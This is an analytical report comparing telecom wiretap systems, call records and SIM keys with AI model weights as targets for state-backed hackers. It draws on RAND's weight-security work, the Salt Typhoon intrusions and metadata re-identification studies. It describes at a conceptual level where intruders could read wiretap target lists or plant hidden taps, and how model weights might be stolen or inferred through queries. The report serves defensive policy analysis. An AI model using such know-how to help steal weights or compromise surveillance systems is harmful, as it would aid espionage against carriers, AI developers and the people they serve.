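# Wiretap Systems, Call Records and Subscriber Keys Compared with AI Model Weights as Targets for State Hackers

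## The four assets and the claim that they are alike

Telephone and mobile carriers hold three things that foreign intelligence services want: the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, the records of who called whom, and the secret keys inside SIM cards. Companies that train the most capable AI models hold a newer asset of the same general kind, the model weights, which are the files of numbers that make up a trained model. All four are digital and mostly in private hands, and a thief can copy any of them without removing the original. These similarities make it easy to conclude that AI developers can learn what to expect from the long history of attacks on carriers.

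### What carriers hold

A lawful intercept system is the equipment and software a carrier uses to copy a person's communications to the authorities under a legal order. When an order arrives, the carrier's compliance staff enter the number or account, and the network starts sending a copy of that person's traffic to investigators at the agency that obtained the order. The system therefore contains a target list, which records the numbers the authorities are tapping and the order for each.

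Carriers have these systems because the law requires them. American police once tapped phone lines by hand. In the 1990s the FBI argued that digital networks were making this impossible and asked for access built into the network, according to Nextgov's *It’s time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say*. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The U.S. Code's *47 USC 1002* requires a carrier to ensure that its equipment can quickly isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they travel, given a court order or other lawful authorization. The interception has to work "to the exclusion of any other communications", so a carrier cannot hand over a whole trunk line and leave the police to sort through it. This protects everyone else on the network, but it also means that the carrier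 must have equipment that can pick out any subscriber, which an intruder could use too.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees CALEA, extended it in 2005 to broadband providers that run their own lines and to internet calling services that connect to the phone network. CALEA's definition of a carrier, in the official text on govinfo, excludes companies insofar as they provide "information services". The FCC leaves most of the engineering to industry. Carriers may build their own system or buy one from the maker of their network equipment. Under the FCC rule that FindLaw reproduces, they can comply by following a published industry standard such as J-STD-025. Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, told Nextgov that CALEA lacks minimum cybersecurity standards. She was commenting on the Salt Typhoon intrusions, in which Chinese state-backed hackers entered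 several large American carriers.

European countries impose similar duties through national law. The Council of the European Union adopted a resolution in January 1995 that listed what police need from network operators. Germany's Telecommunications Act obliges operators to keep interception equipment ready, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets a minister order a company to maintain the capability. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, publishes technical formats for handing over intercepted traffic.

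A call record is a carrier's entry for one call or message. It lists the parties, the time, the duration and often the cell tower, but not what anyone said. Carriers need these records to bill customers, settle accounts with other networks and spot fraud. Billing staff, customer-service agents, fraud teams and network planners use them, and police request them. Of the four assets, call records probably have the widest group of routine users.

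A subscriber key is a long-lived secret stored in two places, the SIM card and the carrier's subscriber database (HSS in 4G networks, UDM in 5G). When a phone joins the network, the network sends it a random number. The SIM card combines that number with the key to compute an answer, the carrier's side does the same, and the network admits the phone if the answers match. The phone checks the network in a similar way, and both sides then use the subscriber key to derive temporary keys that encrypt traffic over the air. The subscriber key never crosses the network. The carrier needs it to tell paying customers from impostors. Machines use these keys constantly, but almost nobody at a carrier has a reason to read one. SIM manufacturers also handle the keys, because they load them onto the cards and supply the carrier with a matching file.

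### What an AI developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, used the term for all of a model's learnable parameters in a report on preventing their theft. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. In the later RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that the thief gets "immediate, deployable capability" and needs no further research.

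An AI developer can't lock its model's weights away as a bank locks up gold while it is serving customers, because it needs the weights to answer every question. Its computers run the text through the weights roughly once for each fragment of the reply, so the weights have to be in those computers' memory. Customers reach the service over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. RAND treated this need for constant online availability as a basic fact about frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) and noted that it limits how far a developer can isolate them. A developer could keep a model entirely offline, but then it could not sell access to it in the ordinary way.

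Developers do more with weights than sell access to them. RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the public API, and installations on another organization's premises. Researchers, engineers and customers all depend on the weights every day, but most of them never need to see the numbers; a customer just sends text and gets text back. RAND thought this made weights easier to protect than a model's architecture, which many engineers must know in detail and could leak from memory.

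### What marks a state attacker

Criminals regularly steal from carriers and software companies, so it matters what a capable state can do that criminals can't. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale. RAND designed its security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match these categories.

| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
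|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate (also insiders, who have less money but more access) | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group, standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

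The clearest difference is that a state can be more patient than a gang, which needs income. A state can spend a year or more on one company and stay undetected in its network. The budgets in the table may understate what a state can do, because it reuses tools and infrastructure it has already paid for. RAND therefore warned against judging a system's safety by the full price of an attack, since one more operation can cost a state far less.

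States also have larger stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor has not yet identified or fixed. Criminals can get them too, and RAND found single zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. But RAND argued that software monitoring and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker who has two zero-days and may well fail against one who has 50. Some states can use legislation to add to their stocks. According to RAND, Chinese law requires those who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the company responsible.

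Recruiting insiders is easier than most people assume, because recruiters can lie about whom they work for. An employee who would never help a foreign government might help a supposed journalist or campaigner, and RAND pointed out that a recruiter can fit the story to the employee's convictions. A state can also train people before they apply for jobs, then use them wherever they are hired. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because of her views on US policy in Central America, and she spied inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade.

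Attackers can also get in through the supply chain, meaning the companies that provide the target's equipment, software or services. Criminals do this too, but a state can even own the supplier. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the encryption in its products, which let them read the classified messages of dozens of countries for decades.

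A state will not necessarily use its best tools. War on the Rocks argued that Salt Typhoon succeeded largely through basic failures on the carriers' side, and pointed to legacy equipment, weak passwords and patches left unapplied for years, all cited at a Senate hearing. An engineer who knew the case described the same hackers to Nextgov as "exceptionally talented" and patient. Both accounts can be right, because a skilled attacker has no reason to use a rare zero-day on a system with a weak password. A successful attack by a state is therefore poor evidence of how much the state could have done. The experts whom RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what criminals and amateurs can do than about what states can do, and many of those with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

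### Three claimed likenesses

The case for treating the four assets as one kind of target rests on three claims: one point of access yields bulk value, few people hold privileged access, and victims rarely notice a theft. Each claim sounds plausible but could be wrong for at least one of the assets.

According to the claim about bulk value, each asset is a concentrated target, a system in which one successful intrusion yields what would otherwise take very many separate ones. Suppose a foreign service wants to listen to 10,000 phones. It can break into them one by one, or it can break into the one carrier system that can tap any of them. If a $10 million operation succeeds in entering that system, and the system can handle 10,000 taps, the cost is $1,000 per phone, which is the entire budget of an amateur in the table above.

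The single intrusion has an even larger advantage in secrecy. If each break-in to a phone has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, the probability that all 10,000 stay secret is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.0045%. This is a toy calculation, and a real service would not mind a few discoveries if they did not expose the rest. Phones are also a less scattered target than the example suggests, because a service that has one good flaw in a popular phone can use it many times for little extra money. RAND cited the surveillance company NSO Group, whose clients could for years run malware on any iPhone without the owner knowing.

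Model weights fit the definition only loosely. A state that fails to steal a model has to train its own, which takes computing power, data and know-how, or imitate the model using a very large number of its answers. Stealing the weights therefore saves the state mostly research and computing, rather than 10,000 smaller thefts.

Privileged access means permission to read, copy or change a sensitive system in ways that ordinary staff cannot. If only a few people have it, the organization holding the asset has fewer people to watch, and a spy has fewer people worth recruiting. There is some reason to doubt that so few people have privileged access to model weights. In 2024 RAND urged developers to reduce the number of people with authorized access, and its experts disagreed sharply over whether a cut to the low tens was necessary or even feasible, which suggests that the number was not already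 small. The claim also seems to fit call records poorly, because many people use them routinely.

The claim that theft can go unnoticed rests on the fact that copying leaves the original in place. RAND also reported that most advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced intruders, often working for states) go undiscovered for years. But a victim who takes years to discover an intruder may still notice the theft eventually, and nobody can count the thefts that are never found. How easily a theft goes unnoticed may also depend heavily on the asset's size. RAND expected the size of weights, which run to terabytes, to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent, whereas a target list is presumably small enough to email.

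### Who has drawn the comparison

RAND's report on AI model weights does not compare them with carriers' systems as targets. It discusses telecommunications mainly as a source of attack methods. Its examples include Carnivore, an FBI tool for monitoring internet traffic, and criminals who hijack phone numbers to steal cryptocurrency.

RAND comes closest to comparing these assets with model weights when it discusses COMP-128-1, an early algorithm for authenticating mobile phones. Its designers meant to keep the subscriber key secret, but attackers could extract the key by running the algorithm repeatedly and studying the outputs. RAND drew a lesson for AI, since someone who sends a model enough queries might in principle work out its weights. The parallel covers only one method of attack on one of the carriers' assets.

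RAND also warned about "break glass" access, the special permissions that organizations give to a few people, including lawyers and law enforcement, for emergencies or legal compliance. Such access bypasses other defenses and often goes to people with little technical training. A lawful intercept system looks like a large, permanent example, although RAND did not make the connection. As a precedent for guarding weights, RAND chose the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organizations that web browsers ultimately rely on to check that a site is genuine. Like weights, those keys are extremely sensitive but must be in use for a service to run at scale.

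The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* cites breaches at American telecommunications companies, Microsoft and the State Department as evidence that Chinese hackers have the means to steal AI models. This argument is about the attackers' ability, so it would hold even if wiretap systems and weights had nothing else in common. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the interception of communication infrastructure among the resources that a state can use in an attack. On that view, a state could use a carrier's network to reach an AI developer, for example by listening to its staff.

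Comparing the assets therefore means drawing on two separate literatures. Work on telecommunications can use decades of known intrusions, while work on model weights is newer and relies heavily on expert judgment and cases from other industries. RAND noted in 2024 that real-world examples of AI-specific attacks were still scarce.

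## Lawful intercept systems: what one intrusion yields

An intruder who gets into a lawful intercept system can steal the target list, which shows whom the authorities are watching. The intruder can also take control of the tapping function and use it to copy the communications of anyone they choose on the network. Following one wiretap through the system shows which parts expose the list and which expose the tapping function.

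### One wiretap, step by step

3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile network standards, maintains a common design for interception. It covers 2G to 5G, according to *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022). ETSI publishes the same design in Europe, most recently in July 2026. National law determines which parts a carrier needs, and American carriers may follow another standard, but every interception system has to do roughly the same jobs. The design documents describe what each part does but include little about attacks, so one mostly has to infer an intruder's options from those functions.

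Suppose a court lets the FBI tap the phone of a man it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service. The order reaches the carrier over an administrative link, which can be electronic or an offline manual process. It gives the man's number or another identifier, whether the FBI wants call data, content or both, the delivery address, and a reference number that ties everything that follows to this order. An intruder who can read what passes over the link sees each new order as it arrives. One who can alter the orders could put the tap on the wrong phone, though investigators would probably soon notice that they were listening to the wrong person.

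The order goes to the administration function, which runs the tap from start to finish and keeps the master record. It holds the complete target list, which ETSI calls the most sensitive information in the system. The list covers suspended taps as well as active ones. If the FBI pauses a tap, the carrier deletes it from the rest of the network, but the administration function should keep the details so that the tap can resume.

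An intruder here could read all of that and also add a target. The administration function issues the digital certificates that parts of the system use to recognize one another, and it keeps records of the carrier's interception work. Someone in full control of it could make a false tap look genuine to the rest of the system, then alter the records to hide it. 3GPP assumes that the master record sits on dedicated equipment that only specially authorized staff can reach. The standard doesn't cover how to keep everyone else out, so each carrier decides that for itself.

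Next, the administration function sends the man's number to the interception points, which are software inside or beside the network equipment that handles calls, messages and data. Some report events, such as the phone joining the network, and others copy content. A single tap may need several of them. The charging system can also have one, which reports billing events from the man's phone.

An interception point has to recognize a target's phone the moment it appears. The carrier can give every point the full target list, which is the simplest option but, in ETSI's words, "arguably the riskiest", because an intruder who compromises any one point gets the whole list. Alternatively, the carrier can keep the full list in the administration function and have the points query it about each phone that joins the network. Those queries take time, and in most jurisdictions the law requires the carrier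 to miss nothing, so the carrier must either delay registration for all its customers or briefly store everyone's events and delete those of people who are not targets.

A list stored at every interception point is much easier to steal than one stored in a single place. If a carrier has 200 interception points, and an intruder has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of compromising each one in a year, the chance of losing a list stored at all of them is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. For a list stored in one equally well-protected place, it is 0.1%. Real points often run the same software, so their failures wouldn't be independent, but that hardly helps the carrier, because one flaw could work on all of them.

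An intruder at an interception point could read the numbers stored there and whatever the point is copying. The intruder could also try to start a tap directly, without it appearing in the master record, much as unknown intruders did at Vodafone Greece in 2004 and 2005. 3GPP specifies that the administration function audits the other components, which should expose the mismatch if the audit works and the intruder hasn't also reached the administration function.

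The copies then go to the mediation function, which puts them into the format the FBI expects and sends call data over one handover interface and content over another. To do this it must hold the target's identifier, the reference number and the delivery address. It handles the output of many taps, possibly for several agencies, so an intruder could read a lot there without touching any interception point. Changing the mediation function may be even more useful, because an intruder who adds a delivery address gets a private copy of everything the FBI receives. An extra address isn't odd in itself, since the design allows delivery to more than one monitoring facility.

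The intercepted data ends up at the FBI's monitoring facility. 3GPP treats that facility as out of scope, so none of the standard's protections apply to the data once it arrives.

### Why a tiny list can be worth more than the calls

The tapping function is a good example of a concentrated target because access to it replaces thousands of separate phone break-ins. But it captures only what people say after a tap starts, and someone has to move the recordings out of the network, translate them and understand them. Unlike reading the target list, adding a tap also changes the system, and an audit might find the change.

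The list is also very small. With 10,000 entries of 200 bytes each, it would take up 2 megabytes, about as much as 22 minutes of an ordinary mobile call.

A stolen list of surveillance targets' phone numbers gets most of its value from what the thief already knows. A phone number doesn't necessarily identify anyone, as Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) points out. But a foreign intelligence service knows which numbers its own agents use, so it only has to check whether they are on the list. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that the service could then learn whom to cut ties with, whom to bring home and whether an agent's cover had failed. He said it could also leave a suspected agent in place and feed false information to the people listening.

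The list also helps when an agent's number is missing from it, because the agent then has some reason to carry on. That reason is limited, since the list covers only orders that this carrier received, and the FBI can follow someone without tapping their phone. Still, the service has few other ways to get this information. Breaking into all the agents' phones wouldn't provide it, because a carrier makes its copies inside the network, without involving the phone. Without the list, the service would need a source inside the FBI, or inside the court or company that handles the orders.

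The list of wiretap targets is more valuable than the calls only to some states. A state with no agents in the country would learn little useful from it, and a state that wants to know what a presidential candidate is planning needs the calls.

### Google's database of orders

Chinese hackers who broke into Google in 2009 sought information about surveillance targets as well as Chinese human rights activists. The Washington Post revealed the search for surveillance targets in a report carried by The Japan Times (2013). Current and former US officials said the hackers had reached a database with years of information about these targets, including court orders. Some of those orders could have signaled active espionage investigations into Chinese agents with Gmail accounts.

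iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring* reported that the most sensitive data included orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. iTnews added that recent comments by a Microsoft executive appeared to corroborate the story. But the officials were anonymous and inferred the hackers' purpose, and it was unclear how much the hackers had learned.

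The Google case shows how hackers can learn who is under surveillance without wiretapping anyone. Officials described the hackers reading about surveillance orders, but did not describe them using Google's systems to carry out new surveillance. Google wasn't acting as a telephone carrier. It had a list of targets because it received surveillance orders and kept records of them.

### Salt Typhoon

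In October 2024, fifteen years after the Google break-in, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers had reached wiretap systems at the carriers themselves, in the intrusions known as Salt Typhoon. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, a senior official told reporters that December that the FBI had been investigating since late spring and early summer.

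The official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the carriers' CALEA systems, but these were only one of several targets and not necessarily the way in. At two of the victims, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. This corrected an early guess by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who had read the first reports as pointing to an intermediary company between the government and the carriers (*China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, 2024).

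By December 2024 the hackers had breached about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile, which said it had caught its intruders early. Reports usually count at least nine major American providers among the victims. Breached.company's *FBI Wiretap Systems Compromised* also lists Charter, Consolidated Communications and Windstream, and puts the number of affected countries at more than 80. The site gives no sources for its figures, and its count of countries is separate from the count of about 80 providers.

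The number of people affected depends on what the hackers took from them.

| What the hackers reached | People affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Communications of selected people | About 150, including people affiliated with Donald Trump | Media reports that Nextgov/FCW repeated in December 2024 |
| Call and text records | More than a million | Breached.company, without a source |
| Systems that carry out wiretaps | No public figure | The FBI confirmed access but not which orders the hackers saw |

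The bottom row matters most for the target list. Crystal Morin, the former intelligence analyst, told Nextgov in October 2024 that the hackers had been able to collect data about people whom American agencies had tapped. That is a reasonable reading of what access to such a system allows, but she wasn't speaking for the investigators. The FBI official declined to specify which FISA systems the hackers had accessed, but noted that CALEA systems handle orders under Title I of FISA. A Chinese service would most want to see those orders because they cover surveillance of foreign powers and their agents.

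The same briefing left open whether the hackers had reached data collected under Section 702, a separate FISA program that targets foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It also left open how the hackers had listened to the 150 or so people. Nextgov/FCW's 2026 article links the carrier breaches to the targeting of Donald Trump's and JD Vance's calls while they were campaigning. The hackers might have used the carriers' tapping functions to listen to calls, or copied traffic from network equipment they already controlled. Investigators may never answer some of these questions, because many of the breached systems kept inadequate logs.

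Officials were also unsure whether the hackers had gone. Jeff Greene of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, said he couldn't be certain because the government still didn't know the scope of the operation.

*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) describes a House investigation into three Chinese state-owned firms that had kept equipment, data center space and network ties in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers. Traffic can cross a network without its owner's help, so this alone doesn't show that the firm took part.

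### The warning from 2022

The US government received a warning about the country's telephone networks in a report dated June 2022, more than two years before the Salt Typhoon story broke. CISA had commissioned the report and withheld it for four years, though the public knew it existed. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner had complained in a letter to the Trump administration that the unclassified report was still hidden, MeriTalk reported. The privacy group EPIC obtained the text through a freedom of information lawsuit and published it on November 19, 2026.

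The report found "major structural vulnerabilities" and warned that outsiders could readily compromise US networks from anywhere in the world, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). EPIC's account shows that the report was about signaling. Telephone networks use the signaling protocols SS7 and Diameter to exchange information about where a subscriber is and how to route a call, and attackers can abuse both.

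Wyden argued that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress could have required security standards for phone companies in time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. One reason to doubt this is that two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not exploit SS7 to get into American networks, although one of them said the group had used it for some early reconnaissance. Fixing the flaws that the report described would therefore not have closed the routes the hackers used. Wyden could answer that he meant general standards, which might also have dealt with weak passwords and missing patches.

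The other reason is that Congress hasn't done much since. Nearly two years after the hacks became public, Warner and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to strengthen telecom security. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes the standards the bill would create as voluntary. The hacks reached presidential candidates' phones and still led only to a proposal for voluntary standards, so an unclassified report about signaling protocols probably wouldn't have led to mandatory ones.

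### The breach at the FBI

Reports appeared in March 2026 that someone had breached an FBI wiretap system. The breach was real, but it is easy to confuse with Salt Typhoon, which entered carriers' networks rather than a network belonging to the FBI.

The FBI began investigating abnormal activity on February 17 and told Congress in early March. On March 23, senior Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident". Insurance Journal (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, described the affected networks as ones the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, but the data officials have described is narrower than that suggests. Security Magazine quotes a notice that refers to "pen register and trap and trace surveillance returns" and personal information about people under investigation. These tools record whom a phone contacts and who contacts it, but not the content.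 Nextgov/FCW's sources said the exposed data included targets' phone numbers and that the system was unclassified.

It is still unclear who carried out the breach and how far it reached. The Justice Department told Congress that the techniques looked sophisticated and that the intruder had used the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor to get past the FBI's controls, but it didn't name a culprit. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected Chinese link, which Nextgov/FCW could not confirm. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a 'Major Incident'* cites a Fox News report that the breach affected only FBI systems in the Virgin Islands. The "major incident" label doesn't necessarily mean the breach was likely to harm national security, because it also applies to breaches that expose a lot of personal information.

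The FBI system is on the law enforcement side of the handover interfaces described above. Investigators there keep their own record of whom they are watching, so a foreign service can learn part of a carrier's target list without breaching a carrier. It may learn even more, because returns from these tools also show whom each target has been in touch with.

### Did the law create the target?

Many computer security researchers blame the requirement to build in access. Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Susan Landau, computer scientists who have studied wiretapping for decades, made this case with twelve colleagues in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The paper opposed giving governments guaranteed access to encrypted data, partly because whoever held the means of access would become a concentrated target. The same reasoning applies to CALEA, which requires every covered carrier to keep such a means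 of access in its network, even if the carrier thinks it is unsafe.

Schneier, one of the twelve, made the point that technology can't distinguish good users from bad. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer and also one of the twelve, wrote after the Salt Typhoon reports that law enforcement agencies act as if wiretapping equipment carried no security risk, while hostile states systematically target it. Bellovin, Blaze and Landau have also proposed an alternative they call lawful hacking, in which police would get a warrant and break into the suspect's own device through existing flaws, so carriers wouldn't need to provide special access.

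The law-enforcement reply is that police need built-in access. The FBI argued in the 1990s that wiretapping could not survive digital networks without it. If that was right, removing the access means giving up a tool that police use against serious criminals and spies. Supporters can add that the access is narrow, since each tap needs an order and targets one person. John Ackerly, a former technology official in the George W. Bush White House, told Nextgov that most requests are an attempt to keep people safe. He wanted clearer and much tighter security standards for the access, but did not call for ending it.

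Salt Typhoon partly supports both sides. At the two carriers that the FBI described, the hackers were already inside before they reached the CALEA systems, so the mandated access did not let them in. They might have been able to copy traffic without it. But a hacker who copies raw traffic from a router still has to find the right person in it, which an intercept system is built to do. The critics therefore have a strong case on the tapping function, because the mandate requires carriers to have a surveillance tool that an intruder would otherwise have to build.

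Their case is weaker for the list of surveillance targets. Gmail is exempt from CALEA as an information service, yet Google still had a database of orders worth stealing. Any company that answers court orders will build up such a record unless it deletes it quickly. Lawful hacking would keep some names off the carriers' lists, but the police would still need their own list, and the FBI breach shows that those can be compromised too. Repealing CALEA would therefore remove a tool for listening but leave much of the information valuable to foreign counterintelligence.

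### What end-to-end encryption changes

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at either end of a conversation hold the keys to decrypt it. The carrier, or an intruder using its equipment, can still copy the traffic, but the copy is scrambled. If a politician makes every call through a properly encrypted app, a foreign service that hijacks the carrier's tapping function will learn very little of what she says. It would have to break into her phone or the other person's, and it hacked the carrier to avoid breaking into phones one by one.

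Ordinary phone calls and text messages don't normally have end-to-end encryption. Encryption with keys that the carrier supplies doesn't prevent interception, and ETSI's text covers how to intercept services that use it. Even when someone uses an encrypted app, the carrier can see when the phone is connected, roughly where it is and how much data it sends, though the app may hide who is at the other end.

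The target list gets no such protection, because it is the authorities' instruction to the carrier rather than part of anyone's conversation, and the system needs the number to carry out the tap. Suppose the suspect in the earlier example uses his phone line only to order pizza and does all his spying through an encrypted app. The FBI's tap might reveal nothing about his spying, but his number would still be on the list, and a foreign service that read the list would know that the FBI had found him.

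## Call records: what bulk metadata reveals

A wiretap captures only what people already chosen as targets say after it starts. Call records cover every customer and go back months or years. They don't include what was said, and American officials relied on that point when leaks in 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting them in bulk. Senator Dianne Feinstein told reporters it was "just metadata", according to an early report on a Stanford study of what such records reveal (Mutchler, 2014).

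### Five lines from one phone

The fields in a call record vary between carriers. Serper, Levi and Dahan (2019), investigators at the security company Cybereason, reported that one group of hackers sought records with the date, time and duration of each call, both phone numbers, the handset's identity number (IMEI) and the cell site. Some carriers record the tower at both ends of the call. *Socio-Geography of Human Mobility* analyzed billing records of this kind for 1.3 million users of an operator in Portugal. A tower there served 14 square kilometers on average, but only 0.13 square kilometers in cities such as Lisbon, the area of a square about 360 meters on each side.

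Suppose a thief has these five invented entries for one woman's phone.

| Start | Length | Direction | Other number | Her tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 07:10 | 2 min | Out | B | 31 |
| Mon 12:41 | 4 min | Out | C | 8 |
| Mon 22:52 | 35 min | In | B | 31 |
| Tue 12:38 | 3 min | In | C | 8 |
| Tue 23:05 | 28 min | Out | B | 31 |

She probably works near tower 8 and lives near tower 31, because she is near tower 31 early in the morning and late at night. B looks like a partner or close friend who lives somewhere else. If an online search shows that C is a cardiology clinic, she may have a heart problem, or she may sell equipment to hospitals. Five lines aren't enough to tell which, but six months of records probably would be. If she buys a new SIM card and keeps her old phone, the phone's IMEI connects the new number to the old one.

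The two towers may even be enough to identify her. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites research in which someone who knew people's home and work addresses could identify up to 35% of a network's users from their two most-visited towers.

### Why the records end up in one place

A carrier collects call records from its many switches and towers because billing and fraud checks need them together. For example, two calls from the same number, made minutes apart in cities that are hours apart, are one sign of a cloned SIM card, and detecting this requires records from both cities.

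Governments have also required phone companies to keep call records. In 1986 the FCC told American carriers to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. A 2006 European Union directive required companies to keep call records for between six months and two years, until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2014.

Once a carrier has all the records together, it can also analyze them for its own business, which may require another copy. Hackers stole AT&T's records from such a copy.

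### What researchers could infer

Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell published the full Stanford study in 2016 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Volunteers installed an Android app that copied their call and text logs and some of their Facebook details. More than 800 people contributed records of over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, according to Stanford University's *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). The logs contained phone numbers, times and lengths, but no cell tower data.

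The researchers first tried to identify the numbers' owners. Simple automated searches identified about a third of them, Boing Boing (2016) reported. Adding manual Google searches and a commercial database raised the figure to 82%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). The team then guessed where each volunteer lived by finding the largest cluster of businesses that the person had called. The guess matched the city on the volunteer's Facebook profile 57% of the time. Someone who steals a carrier's full records wouldn't need to guess this way, because the records include cell tower data that locates people more accurately.

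Partners were fairly easy to identify from phone metadata. In early results from Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), the partner's number was the one called most by over 60% of volunteers in relationships and the one texted most by over 70%. It was harder to tell whether someone had a partner at all.

The medical inferences drew the most attention. In the 2014 analysis of 546 volunteers, Mutchler reported that 57% had been in contact with a health service, 10% with a legal service and 8% with a religious organization. One volunteer had been in touch with several neurology practices, a specialty pharmacy and a hotline for a drug that treats only relapsing multiple sclerosis. Another had spoken at length with cardiologists and called a hotline for a heart monitor. A third had called a gun shop that specializes in AR rifles and a company that makes them. The team confirmed the heart condition and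 the rifle ownership from public sources. It chose not to ask the other volunteers, so the multiple sclerosis diagnosis is likely but unconfirmed.

Guessing each person's faith from the religious organization they called most was right for 11 of the 15 people whose religion could be checked against Facebook. With so few people, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nine in ten.

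The Stanford researchers acknowledged that their sample was small and unrepresentative. An intelligence service would have far more data, and better outside sources to compare it with, so it could probably infer more about an ordinary person than they did. But its targets may be more careful. A diplomat who expects surveillance is less likely than a study volunteer to call a sensitive contact from her own phone.

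*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) examined how many facts about someone's whereabouts it takes to pick out that person's records from everyone else's. The study used 15 months of location data on 1.5 million people, accurate to the hour and the antenna. Four place-and-time points were enough to single out 95% of them. Blurring the data gave little protection, because uniqueness fell with roughly the 1/10 power of the resolution. Under a simple power law, data ten times coarser would still single out about 75%.

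Critics replied that a bigger dataset would contain more lookalikes. One estimate put the share of unique people at only about 1% in a dataset of around 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this with three months of call records from a million people and found that uniqueness fell slowly as more people were added. It estimated that four points would still single out 93% of 60 million people. That figure comes from a model, and the lower bound was 22% with four points and 87% with five. Calling habits matter too, since *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen.

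Picking out someone's records doesn't reveal a name, but a thief with a carrier's own records often has the phone number anyway and can look up its owner. The result matters more for an unregistered prepaid phone. If a foreign service has seen a man use an unknown phone at four places, it can search for the one phone that was at all four.

### Finding people nobody had suspected

Italian police used a similar search to identify a CIA team that kidnapped the cleric Abu Omar from a street in Milan in 2003. They had no names, so they looked for phones that had been active near the spot and found a group that had been calling one another. A court later convicted 23 Americans in their absence. The search was possible only because the carriers had kept everybody's records, including those of people not under suspicion.

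The value of a record store can grow faster than its size, because some patterns are visible only to someone who has both people's records. Suppose a thief has the records of a random 10% of customers and wants to find pairs of people who never call each other but repeatedly use the same towers. The thief has both people's records for only 1% of pairs. Having 20% of customers raises that to 4%, and having all of them covers every pair. Direct calls are easier to find, since either person's records will show them.

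Most pairs of customers are worthless, however, and chance matches multiply just as fast. A carrier with 100 million customers has about 5 quadrillion pairs. If one pair in a million matches by coincidence, searching all the records returns 5 billion false leads. A search that starts from one known intelligence officer returns about 100, which a team of analysts can check by hand. A complete set of records is therefore most useful to an intelligence service that already knows someone to start from.

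Following contacts outward also brings in many irrelevant numbers. NSA analysts could examine the records of anyone within two "hops" of a suspect, meaning the suspect's contacts and those people's contacts. If everyone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, the search would cover 1,641 numbers, including the suspect's own. The Stanford team estimated about 25,000, even after excluding national hub numbers and limiting the records to 18 months. Many of these people may be linked only by calls to the same number, such as a local pizza parlor's. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called such numbers "pizza nodes", according to Boing Boing.

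Call records are a more concentrated target than wiretap systems because they are harder to replace by hacking individual phones. An intelligence service can break into phones one at a time instead of using wiretaps, but it won't find someone it has never heard of that way unless it breaks into nearly everyone's phone.

### Operation Soft Cell

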